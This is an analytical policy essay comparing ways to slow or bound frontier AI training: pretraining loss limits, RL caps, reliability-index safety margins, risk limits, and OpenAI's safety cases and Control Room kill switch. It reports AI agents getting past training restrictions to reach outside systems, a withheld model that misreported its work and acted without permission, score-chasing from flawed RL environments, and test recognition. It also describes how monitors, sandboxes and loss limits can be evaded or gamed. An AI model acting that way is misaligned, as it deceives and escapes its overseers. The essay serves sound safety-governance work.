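o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than either, but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Among recent models, Opus 5.5 also scores higher than the August internal model despite a worse loss.

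Pachocki's reasonable answer on GPT-4.5 is that his limit is meant to track what a company could get out of a base model, and GPT-4.5 with all the RL that went into o3 would presumably have beaten o3. On this view, the limit should apply to GPT-4.5 first because it is the better base model. But o3 was the model people could actually use, and the rule would not have slowed it.

### Gaming the limit and pushing companies towards RL

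Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company near the limit could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model rarely saw. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks such changes could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so nobody outside the company would notice. To look worse on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

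Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contains a single Z, the model gives the right token a probability of zero, so the penalty for that token is infinite, and so is the average penalty over the whole text. Auditors would spot this trick at once. To catch subtler ones, they could read the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out hidden ability and then measure again. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because it works better, and the old measure would no longer suit the new model.

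The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would give companies an incentive to work around it. Kaplan expects they would apply very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper base models, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. He thinks this could be more dangerous than what they do now. When optimisation is strong, a scoring mistake in even one of Anthropic's thousands of RL environments can reinforce misaligned behaviour, including a tendency to chase scores. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

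Kaplan also published scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. He takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models learn more from alignment training, but warns that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise a test, which may partly explain its low score.

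Even without that problem, the scores support only half of his argument. They suggest that a weak base model turns out worse than a strong one after similar post-training. To show that a cap on pretraining would be dangerous, Anthropic would also need to compare models with the same base but different amounts of RL, and the four scores don't include that comparison.

Pachocki worries that better base models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this, but according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he thinks companies can strengthen the monitoring models as base models improve. Pachocki would start from loss, while Kaplan would use it as an early warning alongside tests of the finished model.

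### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

OpenAI's graph is awkward evidence for Pachocki. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level in loss, as Mowshowitz reads it, most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and the graph doesn't correct for that, the later models look worse than they should. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. These doubts don't affect the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which are close together in time and, if SemiAnalysis is right, share a base model.

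Progress across the industry also sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling 4 to 10 times faster, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. Pachocki could reply that existing benchmarks miss the newest abilities, which is one of his reasons for preferring loss. But he also expects each reduction in loss to be worth more as models improve, and so far the index has risen less for each reduction.

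The pause in pretraining was partly a business decision. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI was short of chips and that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Many people considered the large GPT-4.5 a disappointment, and Epoch AI estimates that its successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute. Companies therefore made the switch that Kaplan fears even though no cap pushed them to. The episode shows only that RL was the better use of compute for a while, not that better pretraining had stopped helping.

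Experiments on smaller open models address the question more directly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with hundreds of attempts, solving some problems that the RL models never solved.

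To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and RL raises this to one in two. Someone who asks once is now far more likely to get a correct solution. But the base model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, so RL has only made an existing ability more reliable. If RL also trains the model away from unusual approaches, it may lose a few problems that only those approaches could solve. These results fit Pachocki's account very well.

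One criticism is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that standard, the models trained with RL stayed ahead over many attempts.

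Another criticism is that most of the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model had failed at no matter how many attempts it made. In parts of mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank. So RL may refine skills that pretraining covered well and build skills that it covered badly. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment didn't test RL on a model that had only been pretrained.

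None of these studies used RL on the scale of a leading company, so they can't establish what happened between GPT-4o and o3. Greater reliability alone could explain much of the change. An agent that gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about nine times in ten. If RL produced that improvement, someone worried about a 100-step cyberattack could reasonably call it a new ability, even though the agent could already do every step.

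### How much a pretraining limit would hold back

If RL only draws out what a base model already contains, a limit on pretraining will eventually stop progress from RL too, but nobody knows how far off that point is. OpenAI was still making large gains in 2025 from base models about as good as GPT-4, and the base models of late 2026 are much better. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that companies could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That system could then probably build smarter successors despite the limit on pretraining.

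They also warn that if a rule stops pretraining at a fixed loss but doesn't cover research, companies will keep finding better pretraining algorithms and leave them unused. Spies could steal these algorithms, or they could leak. If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, a developer could apply a year of saved discoveries in one training run and return close to the old trend. Most other slowdown proposals have a similar problem, including the AI Futures Project's own plan to move compute away from research. Somewhat fewer unused discoveries would build up under a perplexity limit because post-training could continue, but allowing post-training is also the limit's main gap.

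Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the perplexity limit. They argue that a later jump does harm only if it outweighs the time gained beforehand, and that companies could start with a crude standard and tighten it. They would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's essay doesn't provide for. They also think any lasting slowdown will need more than perplexity limits. Kaplan's figures strongly support including limits on RL.

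## The case for keeping a safety margin

People fear a model that can do serious harm when nobody can stop it. Supporters of a safety margin would regulate that danger directly, whereas limits on compute and pretraining loss restrict something else. They would set how far a developer must stay from the danger and let the developer choose how to do so. The developer could do less RL, improve its monitoring, or give the model less access.

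Imagine two companies that train identical models with the same amount of RL. One runs its model on an isolated network, where a second model reads every action and a person approves any contact with the outside. The other gives its model ordinary internet access and checks the logs once a week. A cap on RL would apply equally to both, although the second company is in far more danger.

Amodei opens his November essay by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a rule that doesn't account for safeguards leaves out much of what determines the risk. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress so that risk prevention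 could keep up, which also implies that the gap between the two is what needs monitoring.

The AI Futures Project, whose compute minimums would indirectly restrict reinforcement learning, considers a well-run limit on risk better than such fixed rules. One reason is that a company under a compute cap could hardly use a safer training method that needs ten times as much compute. Under a risk limit, the company would have a reason to use the method and to persuade its competitors to do the same.

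Timing is another reason to keep a safety margin. A constant limit on compute provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models are better at helping with safety research. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company needs to withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem, because training the next one at half speed wouldn't be enough.

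A safety margin also works without a definition of RL. If a model gets better at breaking into computers, the margin shrinks by the same amount whether the improvement came from a long RL run, a better base model or better software around the model. A regulator therefore wouldn't have to settle whether RL creates abilities or draws out existing ones. But somebody has to estimate how close the danger is.

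### How engineers define a margin

The lift in the opening section had ropes that would break at twelve times its rated load. That ratio leaves out how well the engineers know the breaking point, or how often people overload the lift. Structural engineers have a measure that includes this uncertainty, called the reliability index. If R is the capacity of a structure and S is the load on it, the index is

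(mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The numerator is the average gap between capacity and load. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, which measures its uncertainty. "Var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. An index of 2 means that the average gap is twice its standard deviation. If R and S are independent and both follow a bell curve, the index also gives the probability that the load will exceed the capacity.

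For an AI company, the load is what a model can do and the capacity is what the safeguards can withstand. The company has to measure both on the same scale, such as the time a skilled person would need for a hacking task. Suppose its security team estimates that escaping from the test environment unnoticed is a 10-hour job, and that the model can do 6-hour jobs. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 hour, the index is 4/√2, or 2.83, and the chance that the model can escape is about 0.2%. If each standard deviation is 2 hours, the index is 1.41 and the chance is about 8%.

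In both cases the safeguards are 1.67 times as strong as the model, but the second company's risk is more than thirty times as high. Both companies would meet a rule that required a ratio of 1.5.

The second company could match the first by strengthening its safeguards until escape became a 14-hour job. It could also switch to a much weaker model, limited to 2-hour jobs. Or it could leave both alone and use better testing to halve the uncertainty in its estimates. That would help it as much as doubling the gap, so a rule based on the index would give companies a reason to pay for good tests.

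The calculation is probably too optimistic for AI, because load and capacity aren't independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at hacking may also be unexpectedly good at fooling its monitor, so a high load tends to come with a low capacity. With standard deviations of 1 hour and a correlation of −0.5, the index falls from 2.83 to 2.31 and the chance of escape rises from 0.2% to 1%. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports one sign of this link. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to, which would help a model get past anyone who reads the reasoning.

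The bell curve is another doubtful assumption. Engineers know how the strength of steel varies because they have broken many samples, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models. The index is more trustworthy for comparing two sets of precautions than for estimating the probability of a disaster.

### The buffers in early company policies

In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI companies wrote margins into their safety policies. They measured these margins in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models with equal effective compute should be equally capable.

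Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Anthropic would set its warning tests to trigger while a model was still about six times below the dangerous level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough, but it did not express the distance to danger as a multiple. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind said it would design early-warning tests to leave an adequate buffer, but it did not specify the buffer's size.

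Anthropic's sixfold buffer equaled about eight months of growth in effective compute. Pretraining compute was growing fourfold to fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability was falling about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing roughly 12-fold to 15-fold a year. A model could pass the warning level just after a test and go unnoticed for three months, which would leave about five months to prepare. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between tests to six months. With the same sixfold buffer, that would have left only about two months, with no allowance for a test that underestimated the model.

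These intervals also suited pretraining better than RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made the model far better at mathematics but raised total raw compute to only about 1.2 times the amount used in pretraining, far too small an increase to trigger a test under any of the three policies. A company that tracked effective compute properly would give the RL more weight, but it would first need to know how much capability the RL had added, which is what the test is meant to measure. A test every three months would eventually catch such a run, though perhaps only after it had finished.

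The numbers were also promises that the companies could revise, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

### How large a buffer needs to be

A safety margin has to cover the progress a model makes before anyone notices the danger and responds. Suppose a model's ability doubles every four months, the company tests it every three months, and new safeguards take two months to build. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level the day after a test. The company finds out about three months later, at the next test, and then needs two more months to build the safeguards. Over those five months, the model's ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4.

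The test may also underestimate the model's ability. If it can do so by a factor of three, the company has to multiply the two factors, which raises the buffer to about seven.

In the hacking example, where escape is a 10-hour job, a sevenfold buffer means the alarm should go off when tests show the model can do 1.4-hour jobs. Even with perfect tests, it should go off at 4.2 hours. The 6-hour model is already past both points, although its chance of escaping today may be only 0.2%. At the assumed rate of growth, it will be able to do 10-hour jobs in about three months, when its chance of escaping will be about one in two.

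The buffer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Months to cover | Growth in that time | Buffer, including test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 2.4 times | 7.1 times |
| Tests every month | 3 | 1.7 times | 5.0 times |
| Safeguards built in advance | 3 | 1.7 times | 5.0 times |
| Tests underestimate by at most 1.5 times | 5 | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Tests every six months | 8 | 4.0 times | 12 times |
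| Ability doubles every two months | 5 | 5.7 times | 17 times |

Halving the test error helps more than tripling the number of tests. Building safeguards in advance helps as much as testing monthly, and a company can build them without knowing exactly when it will need them.

The last row matters because ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes an outside review in which METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If ability used to double every four months and now doubles every two, a company that still has a sevenfold buffer needs a 17-fold one. METR's researchers also thought the pace could increase further. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company had redacted a lot of the report, partly to stop competitors from copying what was driving the speed-up, and accepted that this makes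 METR's work harder to check. An outsider would therefore struggle to verify one of the main numbers in the calculation.

The test error may be getting worse too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A regulator would do better to specify the method of calculation than to write "seven times" into law, because a number that was cautious when the law passed could be unsafe a year later.

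Growth may also be uneven. The four-month doubling time is an average over many models, and a single RL run could produce several months' worth of improvement in a few weeks. A buffer based on the average would be too small in that case unless the company also tested the model during the run. OpenAI has a procedure for reviewing RL runs along these lines.

Large buffers are expensive for companies. If ability doubles every four months, a sevenfold increase takes about eleven months, so a company that keeps a sevenfold buffer and whose tests turn out to have been accurate will have strengthened its safeguards, or stopped training, almost a year before it had to. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to argue that their tests are accurate to better than a factor of three, whether or not they are.

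### The safety margin in the European code

The European Union already asks companies for a safety margin in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

A company that signs the chapter decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, for example by defining tiers of dangerous capability. It then compares its model with those criteria, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to suit the risk in question and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

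- the sources of risk, since a model's capabilities may improve after the company has assessed it
- the assessment, since testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before
- the safeguards, since someone may circumvent or disable them

The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable after it has allowed for this margin.

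The requirement fits the reliability index closely. Later improvement raises the load, poor testing makes the load uncertain, and safeguards that someone might disable make the capacity uncertain. The code also applies during development, so a company can't wait until an RL run is finished and the model is ready for sale to consider the margin.

The code doesn't specify a number for the margin. One company could claim that a margin of 1.5 is appropriate while a competitor uses ten for the same risk, and an official would have to argue with each of them about what "appropriate" means. With the sizing calculation, the official could ask every company for its test interval, its growth estimate, the time it needs to build safeguards, and its record of test errors, then check whether the margin covers them. Companies might still dispute the inputs, but those disputes would mostly be about measurement.

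### A limit on the risk itself

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits on compute, capability and risk. Compute is easy to measure early but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability is a better guide. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are very unreliable.

They recommend using a risk limit to help set the others. A company or regulator would first decide how likely a given harm is allowed to be. It would then work out how a model could cause that harm, find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, and choose safeguards to bring the risk back down. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on tests of capability. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. Without a risk limit,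 a company can define a capability threshold precisely but not know whether staying below it keeps people safe.

AI Futures would eventually go further and limit the risk directly. Under its proposal, the government would require several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, to study each leading company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe during some future period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. The estimates have to cover the future because nobody can correct the rules after an irreversible AI takeover.

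For example, AI Futures suggests a limit of roughly 1% a month for each company. It starts by assuming that, at full speed, moving from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of takeover. It then assumes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States.

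Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)⁵⁴. For that chance to be 60%, p has to be about 0.94%, which AI Futures rounds to 1%. The 75% risk at full speed corresponds to about 2.5% a month, so the limit would require each company to cut its monthly risk by a little over 60%. AI Futures expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any single month would be higher than the average.

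This arithmetic assumes 18 months of development at full speed, but companies trying to stay below the limit would probably slow down. If they took another year, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each would add up to a 60% chance of takeover. Keeping the total at 40% would then require a monthly limit of less than 0.6%. Two more companies would have the same effect as the extra year. Setting a total risk limit for the whole period and dividing it among the companies would be safer, though they would certainly fight over their shares.

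AI Futures admits that its limit, a 1% chance per month that humanity permanently loses control of its future, is enormous by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. There are about 730 hours in a month, so 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit, for something much worse than a plane crash. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulators, who consider it unacceptable for a plant to create a yearly risk of more than one in 10,000 that a member of the public will die. An AI company at 1% a month would create a yearly risk of about 11% that humanity permanently loses control.

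The aviation limit reflects what people are willing to accept, while the 1% monthly limit is an example of what the United States might achieve alone in a race with China. AI Futures would adjust that limit if China also regulated its companies. But a company at 0.9% a month would be obeying the rule, and the public could easily conclude that the government considered it safe.

Even 1% might be very hard to reach. To satisfy the assessors, a company might need a plan for what to do if a training run produces a much more capable model than expected, and another for what to do if it catches its models trying to get unmonitored access to its data centre. It might also need internal rules strong enough to convince the assessors that managers would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

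The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. AI Futures leans towards using early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, because by the time a billion people are dead the government may have lost the power to intervene. But early signs are harder to agree on and still somewhat vague.

AI Futures also recognises that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A limit on near-term risk would give companies little reason to do safety research that pays off years later. It could also miss harm elsewhere, for instance if a competitor steals a model and runs it with weaker safeguards. Such assessments would also be new. The AI Futures proposal depends on numerical estimates of risk, and AI Futures points out that METR's outside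 review of risks at AI companies contained none.

In December, Larsen and colleagues, writing for the same group, wrote that a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete measurement. That is a significant concession from a group that prefers risk limits in principle. It is consistent with AI Futures' proposed order for its rules, which would start with simple restrictions and move to risk limits only after more preparation.

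### Kaplan's proposal

Kaplan ends his reply to Pachocki by proposing three measures, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*: a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors inside each company would verify the results on models that outsiders can't use. Faisal presents these measures as a replacement for a single limit on loss, while 凤凰网科技 reports that companies would track them alongside loss. Kaplan also thinks they could work with Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to develop stronger ones.

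These measures match the parts of a margin quite well. The capability score estimates the load, and it would include what RL had added because companies would measure it after RL. Loss can't replace this score, because a safety margin depends on the most a model is likely to be capable of, and according to Faisal, Kaplan says that loss indicates only the least. But the score averages many benchmarks, which could hide a sharp rise in hacking ability, so a regulator would need separate scores for the most dangerous skills.

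The monitoring tests compare load and capacity directly by testing the model against the safeguards. They would show whether RL had taught a model to hide its actions, even if its capability score had hardly changed. The estimate of research speed would help set the size of the buffer by indicating how much a model might improve before the next test.

Kaplan's plan still does not set a required safety margin. None of the reports by Faisal, 凤凰网科技 and IT之家 gives a score at which a company would have to stop training, or a rate of evasion that would be too high. The waiting period is a fixed limit, so a company with excellent safeguards would have to wait as long as a company with poor ones. However, the authorities could extend the wait under the law that Amodei wants, according to Mynavi News. The plan therefore combines a fixed limit on time with most of the measurements needed for a margin.

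Amodei's other ideas would supply some of what is missing. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain capability, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. The law Amodei wants would let the authorities block a model that fell short. If regulators used Kaplan's measures at these checkpoints and set a required result for each, they would create a safety margin that an auditor could check.

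Anthropic is already trying something similar on its own. It has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and better protect its models' parameters from theft. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and running its models, and is transferring more than 100 others. If the improvements aren't good enough by January, it plans to wait longer. In engineering terms, Anthropic is holding back the load while it increases the capacity. But it will decide for itself how much improvement is enough, and an outside auditor could check that decision only if Anthropic stated its target margin in advance.

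## Safety cases as a condition for continuing a reinforcement learning run

OpenAI requires its researchers to argue in writing that a reinforcement learning run is safe before they start or continue it. Engineers call such a document a safety case, and British nuclear operators have written them since the 1960s. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that other industries adopted the method after a series of accidents, because a company could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. The developer has the burden of proof, and a reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

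Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an RL run, one objective might be that the model can't reach the internet. The developer could argue that three separate barriers would have to fail before it could, and give the results of attempts to break them as evidence. The scope would be the current run, on its current machines and with its current monitor. If the engineers move the run to other machines, the case no longer covers it.

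### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI introduced the requirement after its agents had repeatedly got past restrictions during testing and training and reached outside systems. It first responded by announcing, on 18 August, a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. At that point its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to see how the model behaved. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions no test result that would have been enough.

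In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the newspaper, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to do further RL on the same base model and release a later version instead. A strict cap on RL could hinder that repair, though more RL might also make the problem worse.

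### What the written case must cover

OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They apply only to RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and do not cover employees' or customers' use of the finished model. The fullest account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site, lists alignment, containment and monitoring as the three subjects a safety case must cover.

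Under alignment, the team has to show that it has reduced the risk that the run will teach the model to misbehave. AI agents and people check the practice tasks for flaws, and engineers adjust the graders so that cheating lowers the score. In the earlier checkout example, someone would have to notice before the run that the model could edit the test file. The team also has to track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. The Indian Express reports that developers should set a level of test recognition at which a run may not proceed.

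Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, they might give a low score to an attempt in which the model wrote that it was going to cheat. The update would then make the model less likely to write this, but it might not make the model less likely to cheat, and a monitor reading the reasoning would lose its best evidence of the cheating.

Containment covers both the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works, and the computers that run it. OpenAI proposes using copies of the model saved partway through training to attack these systems. This is a useful test because the attacker is about as capable as the model the sandbox must contain. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, such attacks have revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to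 communicate. The company can fix each flaw it finds, but each one also means that an earlier claim of isolation would have been wrong.

The monitoring system needs high recall, meaning it should catch nearly every instance of the behaviour it is designed to detect, even if that causes false alarms. But it is designed to detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and RL often produces behaviour that nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about listing risks one by one, since a developer can address every listed risk and still miss the one that matters.

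According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines also cover cases where a misaligned model has written training data or graded another model's attempts. The team should be able to trace those uses and remove their effects. This requires intact records, so OpenAI wants transcripts stored in a form that nobody can alter.

### Dissent and vetoes

Once the team has written its safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to reply to the report. The exercise resembles a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why.

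OpenAI's recent history gives it good reason to require a reply. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, and the employees say no new precautions followed. A mandatory report would at least have shown the objection to everyone who approved the work.

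People also have to feel safe writing a harsh report. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, but the researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, the next person asked to write a harsh report will probably have heard about the firings and may feel less safe writing it.

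The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it seven times out of eight. In practice they read the same document from the same team, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all of them.

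The executive responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. That executive may also hold one of the three vetoes, in which case the other two matter more as a check. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem that undermines the case, such as a security flaw.

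### The automatic pause and publication

During the run, an on-call employee has a set time to acknowledge each high-priority alert. If nobody responds in time, the run should pause automatically. This matters because a long run may continue through nights and weekends, when the people who understand it are asleep or off work.

This rule would not have stopped the run that led to the September pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitor detected the model's behaviour and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have stopped at all.

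A rule that the company had announced in August handles this better. If an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, someone has to judge whether the run is safe or stop it, whereas acknowledging an alert takes one click and requires no such judgement.

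After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with one element removed or by generating new attempts. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation. OpenAI has also adopted a timetable, described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. It is to disclose incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, and these will often be the most serious.

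Mowshowitz wants a model's attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. If a model tries 40 times to leave its sandbox and fails each time, the containment has worked, but the attempts are strong evidence about the kind of model the training has produced.

### What is already in force

In September OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make one for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. By 18 November it had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before release, and commits OpenAI to training frontier models without live internet access.

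*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November that enforces part of this requirement in software. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, and each time it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request.

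This works well for stopping RL in particular, because an RL run has to keep generating attempts to learn from. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may continue after the stop, but it soon runs out of new attempts to score. The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene, and in September most of the delay came before that decision. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, nor any figures on how often it stops a job or how many stops are false alarms.

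So an RL run with agents can't proceed at OpenAI without some form of approved safety case. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the September procedure OpenAI follows before approving one. The November post says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a weaker commitment than a promise to review every run.

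### No limit on the amount of RL or the risk

A run needs a safety case whether it is the same length as the last one or ten times as long. The accounts by 卜, The Indian Express and IT之家 mention no maximum for compute, episodes or drift, no required distance between a model's abilities and its safeguards, and no probability of harm that OpenAI would accept. The blocking level for test recognition comes closest to a numerical margin, but The Indian Express reports no value for it. Most of the numbers OpenAI gives are response times.

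OpenAI's older policies express their standard in words. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability. At the Critical level, this requirement also applies during development, including RL runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally.

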